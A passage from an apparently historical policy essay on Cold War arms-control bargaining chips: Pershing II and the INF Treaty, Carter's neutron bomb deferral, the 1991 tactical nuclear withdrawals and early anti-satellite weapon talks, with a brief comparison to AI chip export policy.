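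Woolf's timing argument has a similar weakness, because Gorbachev came to power between the 1983 vote to fund the missiles and their arrival in silos in 1986. That delay does mean a build-up might well affect the talks only after budgets had stopped rising.

Soviet testimony gives Cooper's side some support. Costlow quotes Aleksandr Savelyev and Nikolay Detinov, who wrote that American defence spending and programs such as the Strategic Defense Initiative "greatly troubled the Soviet leadership". They reported that by 1985 Soviet leaders saw agreements as the only way out. Viktor Starodubov, a retired general who had advised the Soviet General Staff on SALT II, recalled that catching up with the United States would have cost too much. These are later recollections, though from people who knew the Soviet side, and they make it plausible that the build-up as a whole gave Moscow a reason to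 negotiate. None of the three men singles out MX, the weapon for which the administration had most often made that argument to Congress.

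## A threat with a stated price: Pershing II, ground-launched cruise missiles and the INF Treaty

In June 1983 the Reagan administration told a senator in a letter what it would want in exchange for MX, then played the statement down. By contrast, in November 1981 Reagan had publicly offered to cancel all the new US missiles planned for Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles of the same class. Moscow agreed in 1987. Woolf notes that analysts often cite the resulting Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty as a near-perfect example of using new weapons as leverage, but she disputes that reading.

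### The SS-20 and the fear of "decoupling"

The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20 in 1976 or 1977 (accounts differ). This vehicle-mounted ballistic missile had a range of about 5,000 kilometres and carried three independently targetable warheads. From Soviet territory it could reach every capital in Western Europe, but not the United States. NATO (1981) counted 252 launchers with 756 warheads by August of that year.

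Soviet leaders seem to have given little thought to how NATO would react to the SS-20. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, cite Vitaly Kataev, a former official in the Communist Party's defence industry department. He recalled that a few party secretaries and the defence minister had approved the missile without expert advice, under heavy pressure from design bureaus and factories. His account counts somewhat against the suspicion in The Christian Science Monitor that many SS-20s were bargaining chips, although he was describing the original decision, not how many missiles followed.

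The SS-20 exposed a weakness in NATO's plans. The Soviet Union and its allies had stronger conventional forces in Europe, so NATO threatened to answer an invasion with short-range nuclear weapons. Moscow could now respond by firing SS-20s at West European cities. The United States had no land-based missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet territory, and using its long-range forces instead would invite an attack on American cities. West Europeans doubted that a president would take that risk, and feared that the SS-20 would separate, or "decouple", their defence from that of the United States. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, raised the problem in a speech in London in October 1977, arguing that the SALT talks had made the American promise to defend Western Europe less credible.

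Woolf points out that much of this problem would have existed without the SS-20. Soviet long-range missiles could already hit the United States, and many of NATO's short-range weapons would have exploded on West German soil. New American missiles would therefore have served a purpose even if the Soviet Union had cut its force.

### The decision of 12 December 1979

Allied foreign and defence ministers met in Brussels on 12 December 1979 and adopted what became known as the dual-track decision. NATO (1979) announced that the United States would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe, each with a single warhead. The cruise missile was a land-based version of the weapon that had complicated SALT II. Deployment would begin by the end of 1983. Meanwhile, the United States would offer to negotiate equal and verifiable limits on both sides' missiles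 of this kind.

The terms for Safeguard and MX shifted from one vote in Congress to the next. In 1979, by contrast, NATO set a deployment date four years ahead and said publicly what might change the plan, so allied governments could accept a deal on those terms without losing face. NATO called for equal limits without giving a number, and two years later Reagan proposed setting them at zero.

In the communiqué, NATO presented the missiles as a military requirement as well as something to trade. It said that a commitment to deploy was "necessary to meet NATO's deterrence and defence needs", and that successful talks could "modify the scale" of those needs. The next day, the British government told Parliament that some modernisation was "essential" (Hansard, 1979). On a plain reading, NATO was offering to deploy fewer missiles, not to cancel them all.

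The plan also depended on five allied governments. West Germany would take all the Pershing IIs and 96 cruise missiles, Britain 160, Italy 112, and Belgium and the Netherlands 48 each. The allies acted together and cautiously, partly because Carter had embarrassed several of them by shelving the neutron bomb in 1978. Their voters mattered to Moscow because if a host country refused the missiles, the Soviet Union would avoid them without conceding anything. The National Security Archive's *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* recounts the mass demonstrations that followed. The protest movements were local in origin, though the KGB tried to infiltrate them, according to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter in a biography of the American negotiator Paul Nitze. The chance of deployment without a deal (p in the earlier illustration) therefore depended on elections and parliaments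 in Western Europe, and Moscow worked hard to lower it.

### From a freeze to zero

Moscow at first refused to negotiate but relented in less than a year. The table lists the main offers and draws mostly on the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988).

| Date | Source of offer | Soviet missiles | American missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Soviet Union | Freeze at the current number in Europe | None |
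| November 1981 | United States | None anywhere | None anywhere |
| July 1982 | Nitze, informally | Sharp cut in SS-20s | Cruise missiles only |
| March 1983 | United States | Any equal number of warheads worldwide | The same number, below the planned 572 |
| October 1983 | Soviet Union | About 140 SS-20 launchers in Europe | None |
| October 1985 | Soviet Union, informally | Enough warheads in Europe to match American, British and French ones | 100–120 cruise missiles, for a limited time |
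| January 1986 | Soviet Union | None in Europe | None in Europe |
| October 1986 | Both, at Reykjavik | 100 warheads, all in Asia | 100 warheads, all in the United States |
| July 1987 | Soviet Union, accepting an American idea | None anywhere, including shorter-range missiles | The same |

The offer of November 1981 became known as the zero option. Time reported that the idea came from Europe and that Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, had extended it to SS-20s in Asia because the Soviet Union could move them west. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger argued for it at a National Security Council meeting on 13 October. "The Soviets will certainly reject an American 'zero option' proposal," he said, but the United States would look like "the White Hats" whatever they did. Dobrynin told Nitze he could not believe Reagan was serious. According to *Reagan's Zero Option* in Air &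 Space Forces Magazine, many arms control specialists also thought the offer was propaganda.

Weinberger expected Moscow to refuse, but he also thought the United States would gain if it accepted. Perle's motives are less certain. Some former officials told Cooper that Perle had meant the global ban as a "poison pill", while two others said it was a response to Japanese objections to a treaty that would move SS-20s from Europe to Asia. Reagan seems to have meant the offer sincerely. He wrote in his diary in January 1982 that he had told his negotiators "even 1 nuclear missile in Europe was too many". Most likely, Reagan wanted the zero option to be adopted, while some of his advisers supported it because they expected Moscow to reject it.

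Nitze considered zero a good opening position but doubted that it would be the result. On 17 July 1982 he took his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, for a walk in the woods outside Geneva and showed him a compromise that nobody in Washington had approved. The usual figures are 75 launchers for each side in Europe, with the Soviet launchers carrying 225 SS-20 warheads and the American ones 300 slower cruise missiles. The United States would have given up Pershing II, and the Soviet Union would have frozen its SS-20s in Asia at 90.

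Neither government adopted the formula. A White House official wrote that Nitze had gone "far beyond his instructions" and might have undercut the zero option by discussing anything else. Within a year, however, Reagan had moved closer to Nitze's position. In March 1983 he offered an interim agreement with any equal number of warheads on each side, though he did not offer to give up Pershing II.

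Soviet offers also improved as the deployment date approached. In October 1983, Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, proposed to keep about 140 SS-20 launchers in Europe, with 420 warheads. Moscow later said it had 243 launchers in Europe in mid-1984, so the offer implied a cut of roughly 100. In return, the United States would have to deploy none of its new missiles. Andropov justified the imbalance by counting British and French missiles against his own. The United States suggested 420 warheads for each side worldwide, and Moscow refused.

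The threat of deployment had therefore led to a better Soviet offer before any of the missiles were operational. If Washington had wanted only to trade the missiles for a smaller SS-20 force, it could have explored this offer further. But the allies who made the threat credible also ruled out some settlements. NATO had promised its members equal limits, and Britain and France would not let the superpowers bargain over British and French forces.

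### The walkout and the return

The West German parliament approved the Pershing II deployment on 22 November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks the next day. Moscow resumed building SS-20 bases in the western Soviet Union, moved shorter-range missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and sent missile submarines closer to the American coast. Over the following year it started building more than ten new SS-20 bases, the most in any year since the program began. NATO had said in 1979 that it wanted to avert an arms race in Europe, but for the moment its decision had intensified one. Woolf concludes from these events that the deployments alone were unlikely to have produced a treaty.

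Moscow nevertheless returned to negotiations without getting the missiles removed. In June 1984 it proposed talks on weapons in space, and the United States replied that it also wanted to discuss nuclear missiles. On 22 November the two governments agreed to negotiate on both. Secretary of State George Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, settled the arrangements in Geneva in January 1985, while Andropov's successor, Konstantin Chernenko, was still in office. Gromyko did not insist that the United States first withdraw the missiles it had deployed. The talks opened on 12 March, the day after the party chose Gorbachev to replace Chernenko.

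Several American officials told Cooper that the missiles caused this change. Ronald Lehman, then on the National Security Council staff, recalled that Soviet negotiators "began to get serious in 1985", before Gorbachev took over. Elaine Bunn, who worked on the talks, called the deployments "absolutely essential". Both knew the negotiations well, but they were describing Soviet motives from the American side, after a success for which their government took credit.

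The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history supports them only in part. It also credits allied firmness with bringing Moscow back to the talks, but describes the Soviet position in the spring of 1985 as basically unchanged. The position had hardened in one respect, because Moscow now wanted the United States to remove its missiles in exchange for an end to the Soviet countermeasures of 1983. Moscow had returned to the talks before Gorbachev took power but had not yet conceded anything.

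Moscow may have returned to the talks for a reason other than the missiles. American officials thought the proposal for space talks was aimed at the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defence program. At the end of 1984 the United States had only 54 Pershing IIs and 48 cruise missiles in service, fewer than a fifth of the planned 572, although Cooper writes that Moscow returned as the deployments neared completion. If the missiles did bring Moscow back, the deployments still to come probably mattered as much as the missiles already in place.

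### Gorbachev's concessions

The talks first made real progress in October 1985, when Soviet negotiators said informally that they could temporarily accept 100 to 120 American cruise missiles if the United States removed all its Pershing IIs. In January 1986 Gorbachev offered to remove every Soviet and American intermediate-range missile from Europe, without asking for extra Soviet missiles to offset the British and French ones. He still wanted Britain and France to promise not to enlarge their forces, but he dropped that demand later in the year.

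The January offer was part of a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons in stages. Savranskaya and Blanton trace the plan to the Soviet General Staff, under Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev. According to Gorbachev's spokesman Andrei Grachev, its drafters thought the United States would almost certainly refuse and saw it as good propaganda, much as Weinberger had seen the zero option. Gorbachev took the plan seriously, and Grachev believed Gorbachev used it to trap his own military into supporting deep cuts. In both capitals, officials made a sweeping proposal they expected the other side to reject, and a leader who believed in it held them to it.

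At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in principle on 100 warheads each, with none in Europe, which for the Soviets meant 33 SS-20s. Gorbachev also accepted on-site inspection in principle, but he made the whole arrangement conditional on limits on SDI, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

Gorbachev separated intermediate-range missiles from the package four months later. The National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987) records him complaining to the Politburo on 26 February 1987 that the Geneva talks were coming to a dead end. Gromyko suggested that they might "tear the SS-20s from the package", although he called this a step backwards. Gorbachev announced the decision two days later.

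In a memorandum the day before the meeting, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev had argued for dropping the link to SDI mainly because of American politics. The Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, the Republican right was strong, and Moscow had to offer something new soon if it wanted any agreement before he left office. Eduard Shevardnadze, now the foreign minister, added that the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear tests and needed to repair its image in Europe. Savranskaya and Blanton also write that Gorbachev's circle had become less afraid of SDI, partly because Soviet scientists doubted that it would work. These reasons for dropping the link had little to do with Pershing II, and they leave open why Gorbachev wanted the American missiles gone in the first place.

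Gorbachev then conceded more than the zero option had required. When Shultz visited Moscow in April, he asked for limits on shorter-range missiles and for an American right to match any that the Soviet Union kept. The United States had deployed none. Gorbachev preferred to eliminate them all, including the Oka, a new missile that NATO called the SS-23. The Soviet military had tested the Oka only to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's eventual limit of 500, and argued for leaving it out. Gorbachev and Shevardnadze kept Akhromeyev away from that part of the meeting, and the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". The military's case was weaker than it looked, because an internal Soviet paper from October put the missile's real range at up to 600 kilometres.

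Allied politics also shaped the last months. NATO debated whether to accept the "double zero", the elimination of both classes of missile. Helmut Kohl, Schmidt's successor, favoured it most, and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, had the greatest doubts, according to the National Security Archive (2019). The allies endorsed it in June, and Gorbachev formally accepted a worldwide version in July. That left the older Pershing IA missiles, which belonged to West Germany but carried American warheads. The United States refused to negotiate over an ally's weapons. Reagan privately appealed to Kohl, who announced on 26 August that West Germany would give up the missiles once the superpowers had eliminated theirs.

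### What each side destroyed

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. According to the Office of the Historian's *Milestones*, no earlier treaty had required the parties to destroy existing weapons instead of limiting future ones.

| Country | Intermediate-range missiles destroyed | Shorter-range missiles destroyed | Total |
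|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 677 | 169 | 846 |
| Soviet Union | 889 | 957 | 1,846 |

Woolf gives the same American total but puts the Soviet one at about 1,750, probably based on the 1,752 missiles that Moscow declared when it signed. The other, higher total is the number the Soviet Union had destroyed by the end of the elimination period in 1991. On either count, the Soviet Union gave up about twice as many missiles as the United States, and each SS-20 among them carried three warheads. The Soviet total also included 239 Okas and many ageing missiles that Moscow was already retiring.

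Inspectors from each country could visit the other's missile bases, storage and repair sites, test ranges and the sites where it destroyed the missiles. They could also permanently monitor the gates of one assembly plant in each country. The plant monitoring mattered because the Soviet Union still built the SS-25, a permitted ICBM with a stage much like one in the banned SS-20. Moscow had resisted detailed talks on verification as late as 1986, but in March 1987 it surprised the Americans by accepting inspection at "any time and place", and then offered more access than the United States wanted to give. A complete ban made the inspectors' work easier because a single banned missile anywhere would be a violation.

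### Did the missiles bring Moscow to the treaty?

Soviet leaders wanted Pershing II gone, and the evidence for this is better than any that survives for MX. Gorbachev described the missile to colleagues as "a gun pressed to our temple", because it could reach its targets within minutes and might destroy Soviet command posts before anyone could respond. American specialists thought it lacked the range and accuracy for that, but Soviet leaders never believed them. Savranskaya and Blanton report that the Soviet military supported the treaty, despite its anger over the Oka, because the treaty removed the Pershing IIs.

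But Andropov and Chernenko had faced the same threat and responded by deploying more SS-20s. Dobrynin later wrote that Reagan's belligerence had "backfired" in those years by hardening the Soviet position. Gorbachev wanted to relieve the Soviet economy of the arms race, and he saw the treaty as a first step towards halving strategic weapons while Reagan was still president. He was also willing to make concessions without a treaty, and a year after signing this one he announced large cuts in Soviet conventional forces. He might have reduced the SS-20 force even if NATO had not deployed its missiles, though it is hard to see why he would have eliminated it.

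The American missiles seem to have given Moscow a reason to make concessions, and Gorbachev was willing to concede far more than his predecessors to have them removed. The Soviet offers of 1983 suggest that, without him, the threat would have secured a cut of perhaps two-fifths in the SS-20s facing Europe.

The treaty eliminated American missiles that NATO had said it needed in any case. Nixon, Kissinger and Scowcroft all criticised it for taking nuclear weapons out of Europe while the Soviet Union kept its advantage in conventional forces. Weinberger wanted to keep some of the missiles with non-nuclear warheads, but Reagan overruled him. The United States could give up the missiles mainly because Reagan disliked them and most allied governments were glad to be rid of a divisive issue. It had also publicly offered the zero option for six years, so refusing when Moscow agreed would have been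 awkward.

In October 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the treaty, having accused Russia for several years of developing a cruise missile that violated it. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

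## Restraint without a return: Carter and the neutron bomb

NATO's offer of December 1979, which had a deadline and public terms, followed a failure with another weapon. In April 1978 President Carter postponed production of the neutron bomb and asked the Soviet Union for restraint in return, but he did not say what restraint he wanted, and he got none. This was unreciprocated restraint, in which one side holds back a capability and gets nothing from its rival.

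### A warhead for stopping tanks

"Neutron bomb" was the popular name for the enhanced-radiation warhead, a small hydrogen weapon that releases more of its energy as neutrons, and less as blast and heat, than other nuclear warheads. Neutrons penetrate armour, so the warhead could disable tank crews while doing less damage to nearby towns. The US Army planned to fit it to artillery shells and to Lance, a short-range missile already in Europe. NATO had fewer tanks than the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact and expected to fight an invasion in densely populated West Germany.

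Supporters argued that a less destructive weapon would make NATO's threat to use it more believable, and war therefore less likely. Opponents replied that a nuclear war would be easier to start if the weapon seemed easier to use. *Prelude to the Euromissile Crisis* (van Dijk, 2015) reports that American officials had briefed the allies by 1976 and heard no objections.

The public learned of the weapon on 6 June 1977, when Walter Pincus reported in The Washington Post that the federal budget contained money for a "neutron killer warhead". The story surprised the White House. One staff member recalled Defense Secretary Harold Brown asking what the newspaper was talking about. But Viola (2015), in *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981*, cites a study by Vincent Auger that found Brown had known about the warhead but had not expected a controversy.

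Opponents soon described the neutron bomb as a weapon that killed people and spared buildings. In July Egon Bahr, a leading member of West German Chancellor Schmidt's Social Democratic Party, called it a symbol of perverted thinking. Kristina Spohr Readman's *Germany and the politics of the neutron bomb, 1975-1979* describes how the argument between Bahr and Schmidt turned a secret government matter into a public dispute.

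### Who would go first

The Senate would fund the warhead only if Carter stated that it was in the national interest. Because the weapon was meant to defend Europe, Carter wanted the allies to endorse it and agree to deploy it before he decided on production. In September, Schmidt told Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, that the United States had to decide on production alone, before NATO discussed deployment. He also refused to let West Germany be the only country to accept the weapon. Brzezinski thought the other suitable hosts were Belgium and the Netherlands.

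The idea of trading the warhead came out of this deadlock. In November two members of Brzezinski's staff wrote that "no amount of public education" would silence criticism of a decision to deploy, but that cancelling would hurt Carter in Congress. They suggested linking the weapon to arms control, as the West Germans wanted. Schmidt's government needed to show voters that it had first tried to trade non-deployment for something from Moscow. The offer was therefore meant to win over Western opinion at least as much as to obtain a Soviet concession.

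American officials considered seeking one of two Soviet concessions in exchange for the neutron bomb: restraint on the SS-20, which Brown favoured, or a cut in Warsaw Pact tanks. The tank cut would probably have been negotiated in the Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions talks, an East–West negotiation about conventional forces in Central Europe. In December the British defence secretary, Fred Mulley, wondered whether Moscow would give up anything for a weapon that nobody had yet produced. Britain also thought that neither the force-reduction talks nor SALT was the right place for an offer, and a Dutch official asked in the margin of the report where the right place was.

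The United States decided to seek a concession on the SS-20. In a letter of 22 February 1978, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the Dutch foreign minister that the United States was prepared to produce the warhead, but would not deploy it if the Soviet Union gave up deploying the SS-20. The allies were to support an announcement of these terms and say they were ready to accept the weapon if Moscow refused. American diplomats presented the same terms to the NATO council two days later, though some allies still discussed asking for a concession on tanks instead.

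### What Moscow offered

Soviet leaders wanted to stop the weapon. Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter on 5 January 1978 (translated in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission*, 1978) that an American decision to go ahead would force the Soviet Union to "meet the challenge", as it had done after the United States built the atomic bomb. He proposed that both sides renounce the production of neutron weapons and said he was ready to negotiate at any moment.

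A mutual ban would have suited Moscow much better than NATO. The weapon's main use was against large tank forces, and the Warsaw Pact had more tanks. Brezhnev was offering to give up a weapon he needed less than NATO did, and his proposal would not have limited either the SS-20 or the tanks.

The Soviet Union also supported the protests in Western Europe. The Dutch Communist Party ran a campaign called "Stop the Neutron Bomb" with Soviet and East German help, and it collected 1.2 million signatures in a country of about 14 million people. The CIA calculated that the United States would have to spend over $100 million to duplicate the whole Soviet effort against the weapon. Van Dijk thinks this estimate is too high. East Germany, for instance, spent about half a million guilders, or roughly $250,000. Van Dijk attributes the opposition much more to public unease about the arms race than to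 communist propaganda, and the CIA and Dutch intelligence also accepted that the opposition was genuine.

Dutch churches also opposed the weapon, as did many officials and members of the governing parties. The defence minister, Roelof Kruisinga, resigned over it in early March. On 7 March Dutch officials told the West Germans that they could not imagine neutron weapons on Dutch soil, and the next day parliament passed a non-binding resolution against production. That left Belgium as the only likely second host, and its government was also reluctant.

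### Carter's reversal

By mid-March the American and West German governments nevertheless had a plan they thought would work. NATO's secretary-general would announce that the alliance supported the American proposal, and governments with doubts would make no comment. Carter rejected the plan over the weekend of 18 March, pointing out that nobody had firmly agreed to take the weapon if the talks failed.

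On 4 April Carter asked the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, "Would you do it alone?" Genscher repeated that another country had to take part. Brzezinski told him that this condition "gives the Russians an opportunity to wage a propaganda campaign for one year".

Carter had wanted to cancel the weapon. The journalist Richard Burt, interviewed that month on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Carter and the Neutron Bomb*, said that an urgent cable from Schmidt helped Carter's advisers persuade him to reconsider. Carter deferred production instead. In his *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President* (1978), issued on 7 April, he said that Soviet restraint in building and deploying conventional and nuclear weapons would influence his later decision. He also ordered new warheads for Lance and the 8-inch gun that could later take the neutron components.

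Carter's reasons are still disputed. Viola argues that Carter feared a limited nuclear war would grow into a general one and saw little military value in the weapon. Viola rejects the two usual explanations, moral scruples and European reluctance to host it, but also quotes an August 1978 note in which Carter told Brzezinski he would produce and deploy the weapon "if Europeans will commit to accept them". This suggests that European reluctance mattered more than Viola allows, although Carter clearly had doubts of his own.

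### Why nothing came back

Within days, Tass, the Soviet news agency, called the deferral mere tactics and objected to the attempt to link it to Soviet cuts, according to Press' *Moscow* (1978). Tass said Carter wanted to prepare West European opinion for later deployment. Brezhnev himself rejected a trade when he visited Bonn in May. By then the American demand had changed again. Press' *Brezhnev calls for cuts, but Bonn firm on N-bomb* (1978) reported that the United States wanted reductions in Warsaw Pact forces in Central Europe.

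Within three months, American officials had asked for an end to SS-20 deployment, then for general restraint, and then apparently for troop cuts. NATO never announced the February terms because Carter stopped the plan first. In his April statement, Carter promised only that Soviet conduct would influence a later decision, so Soviet leaders could not have known how much restraint would be enough or what they would get for it.

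Asking for a specific Soviet concession might not have helped if that concession was giving up the SS-20. Lance was a battlefield weapon that could not reach Soviet territory from West Germany. The Soviet Union was also already deploying the SS-20, while the United States had not yet produced the neutron warhead. Cuts in Soviet tanks were a more natural exchange, because the warhead was meant to destroy tanks. But Soviet leaders would still have had to cut existing forces to stop a weapon that the United States might never deploy.

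As in the earlier illustration, a rival will concede less to stop a weapon that is less likely to be deployed. Soviet leaders had good reason to wait, because Western protest was reducing the chance of deployment and required little of Moscow. West Germany's condition reduced that chance further, since one refusal in Brussels could now keep the weapon out of West Germany as well.

They were not certain that waiting would work, however. In late March the Dutch ambassador in Moscow reported that the Soviets were worried that the Dutch government's formal position would cancel out the effect of the protests within NATO, and disappointed that the campaign had done less well in West Germany and Belgium. A firm allied commitment to deploy might therefore have strengthened the American position, though probably not enough to make the Soviets give up the SS-20. When NATO did make such a commitment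 in 1979, for much more threatening missiles, it took eight years and a new Soviet leader to secure the SS-20's removal.

Carter probably gave up less leverage than his critics thought, but he missed a smaller bargain. Once he had decided against production, he could have explored Brezhnev's proposal for a mutual ban, which would have restricted the Soviet Union too. But inspectors would have had trouble telling neutron warheads from others, and Carter wanted to keep the option of building the weapon. *Slow fuze on the neutron bomb*, an article in *Foreign Policy*, noted that the Kremlin had shown some willingness to forgo production. It also said the political reaction to the deferral might virtually compel Carter to build the weapon unless Moscow showed restraint.

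### Schmidt's grievance and Reagan's stockpile

The deferral did more harm among allies than good in Moscow. The Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST), which collects American diplomats' recollections, reports that Schmidt had used much of his political capital to persuade his party to support deployment. He and other European leaders blamed Carter for abandoning a compromise they had accepted despite some political damage at home. Brzezinski privately called the Europeans "gutless" but later accepted some of the blame for not keeping Carter informed about the talks within NATO.

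Some in allied governments supported the postponement. David Owen, then British foreign secretary, wrote in 1978 that it was "absolutely right", as he recalls in *Enhanced Radiation Weapons*. But the quarrel made American officials more determined to go through with the longer-range missiles that NATO approved in 1979.

The United States meanwhile held back less than it appeared to. Viola found that the country made components for neutron warheads between 1978 and 1980 but did not assemble them. In March 1980 Carter told Franz Josef Strauss, the premier of Bavaria, that "we are still building the neutron bomb". Tass therefore had some grounds for saying that Carter had not really renounced the weapon. The remaining work let Moscow deny that he had made a concession, even though he lacked the allied support to make deployment likely.

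In 1981 Reagan decided to produce complete neutron weapons and store them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb*. Stanford University's *ERW* places the stockpile in the United States. Reagan therefore didn't need a European host, the problem that had defeated Carter's plan. But the weapons would have been useful only in Europe, so in a crisis NATO would have had to reopen the question of hosting them.

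### The withdrawals of 1991

Ten years later, the United States gave up tactical nuclear weapons without a treaty, and the Soviet Union followed. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range ballistic missile warheads, including the neutron weapons. He also ordered tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines. Bush called on Soviet leaders to take similar steps but did not make the American withdrawal depend on their agreement.

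Gorbachev replied on 5 October. He promised to eliminate Soviet nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for tactical missiles, and to remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and most types of submarine.

Bush had said exactly what the United States would do and asked for much the same in return, whereas Carter had offered to hold back one kind of weapon in the hope of Soviet restraint on others. Bush was also withdrawing weapons that existed, and he did not reserve the right to resume a program if the Soviet answer disappointed him. A Soviet leader could match his steps without first working out what they were worth. The same difference would matter if the United States released AI chips to China without a Chinese concession, hoping for unspecified goodwill.

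Circumstances mattered at least as much as the wording. After the failed coup of August 1991, both governments had reason to worry about Soviet nuclear weapons scattered across republics that were breaking away. Gorbachev needed to bring many of them under safer control whatever Bush did. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so the United States no longer needed nuclear artillery shells in Germany to stop an invasion, and Bush lost little by removing them. In 1978 Brezhnev had no comparable reason to want fewer SS-20s or tanks.

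The speed of the exchange also meant that neither government accepted inspections or a binding limit, and no one could ever confirm how many warheads the Soviet Union, and later Russia, had destroyed.

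## Bargaining from behind: anti-satellite weapons and the talks of 1978–79

In March 1978, the month he turned against the neutron bomb, President Carter decided whether the Pentagon could plan to test an anti-satellite weapon in space. This time he took his advisers' advice about leverage, which was to make Moscow believe that the United States would build the weapon unless the two countries agreed on limits. But the Soviet Union already had a working anti-satellite weapon, and the United States had only a design to offer in exchange.

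### Two ways to reach a satellite

A satellite follows a predictable path, so an attacker who tracks it can calculate where it will be. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons* describes two methods of interception. A direct-ascent missile climbs straight to a point on the target's path. A co-orbital interceptor is a satellite that circles the Earth at least once as it approaches the target. An interceptor that cannot steer accurately in its final approach needs a nuclear warhead to destroy the target despite missing it. An attacker can also jam a satellite's signals without damaging it.

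The United States had the first anti-satellite weapons. In 1959 a missile launched from an American bomber passed within 20 miles of a satellite, and during the 1960s the Army and then the Air Force kept nuclear-armed interceptors on Pacific islands. The Air Force formally retired the last of them in 1975. The Soviet Union tested a co-orbital interceptor from 1968 to 1971 and resumed testing in 1976.

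In the Soviet tests, one rocket launched a target and another launched a "hunter-killer" satellite, which approached the target and exploded. Wilson (1979) counted 14 such tests in the Washington Post report *Soviets Ceased Antisatellite Testing 11 Months Ago*. The interceptor could threaten American reconnaissance satellites in low orbits, but not the communications and missile-warning satellites about 23,000 miles up.

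Some American officials had long thought that the United States would lose more than the Soviet Union from a contest in anti-satellite weapons. George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, had opposed anti-satellite missiles because satellites mattered far more to the United States than to the Soviet Union, which he argued could get most of its information from the American press. By the late 1970s the United States also needed satellites to check Soviet compliance with SALT, especially after it lost its monitoring stations in Iran in 1979.

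### A weapon with a purpose of its own

In 1976, a panel advising President Ford asked for a new American anti-satellite weapon. According to *Memorandum From the Deputy Chief of the Office of Assistant Director (Smith)*, the panel was worried about Soviet satellites that located American warships and sent their positions to ships and submarines armed with long-range missiles. It wanted a weapon that could destroy six to ten low-orbit satellites in a week. The panel did not intend the weapon as an answer to the Soviet interceptor or expect it to deter attacks on American satellites, and it advised against waiting for arms talks. Ford approved a program two days before he left office in January 1977.

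The American anti-satellite weapon was a poor bargaining chip. Even if Moscow had scrapped its own interceptor, the Soviet satellites that tracked American ships would still have been in orbit, and the Navy would still have wanted a way to destroy them.

The resulting design was a small cylinder, nicknamed the "flying tomato can", that would home in on a satellite's heat and destroy it by collision. An F-15 fighter would carry it to high altitude on a two-stage rocket. Pentagon specialists considered it far superior to the Soviet weapon, but in 1979 they did not expect to flight-test it before the following year.

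Carter proposed limits on anti-satellite weapons to Moscow in March 1977, and the Pentagon announced that it was speeding up its military space programs. In September Carter chose the most ambitious of four negotiating options, a comprehensive ban under which the Soviet Union would dismantle its interceptor. The United States would keep developing its own weapon but not test it. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had opposed any ban. According to Townsend's *Moving Beyond an ASAT Testing Ban*, Brown argued that the Soviet Union could hide a few interceptors or quickly build more, while the Americans had almost no experience with them. Brzezinski favored a ban and at first did not want an American weapon.

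By February 1978 Brzezinski wanted Carter to lift the restriction on testing before Secretary of State Vance approached the Soviets, "to assure that they have this message", according to a note in the State Department's *Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Weapons and Talks* records. Defense Secretary Harold Brown agreed. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown*, Brown (1978) wrote that lifting the restriction would make the Soviets more likely to accept by showing a "firm intent" to get the weapon quickly. He noted that the Pentagon could show this intent sooner by assembling an interceptor from available parts, launching it on a Minuteman missile and staging a demonstration within a year, for about $50 million. He advised against this because it might take resources from the real program.

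In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance*, Vance preferred to decide on testing later, which would imply that the decision depended heavily on whether the Soviets kept testing. This came closer to offering a trade, since Moscow could have avoided American tests by ending its own. Carter sided with Brown and removed the restriction in a directive on 10 March. The directive was still a fairly weak signal, because the Pentagon planned no flight tests before 1981.

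### Helsinki, Bern and Vienna

The White House had not decided whether a ban was in the American interest. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* shows that in February 1978 senior officials ordered a study of whether to accept a treaty that preserved the Soviet lead or let both sides test until they were closer to equal. Meanwhile, Vance was to suggest an immediate halt to tests and, as a modest first step, an agreement that defined an attack on a satellite as a hostile act.

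Delegations met in Helsinki in June 1978, in Bern in January and February 1979, and in Vienna from April to June 1979. The Soviet Union had tested its interceptor on 19 May 1978, less than three weeks before the Helsinki round, then paused testing. According to *ASAT Arms Control Paper* (1978), which was sent to the CIA director, Stansfield Turner, Soviet negotiators seemed open to a promise not to interfere with satellites but would not discuss a comprehensive ban or a ban on tests.

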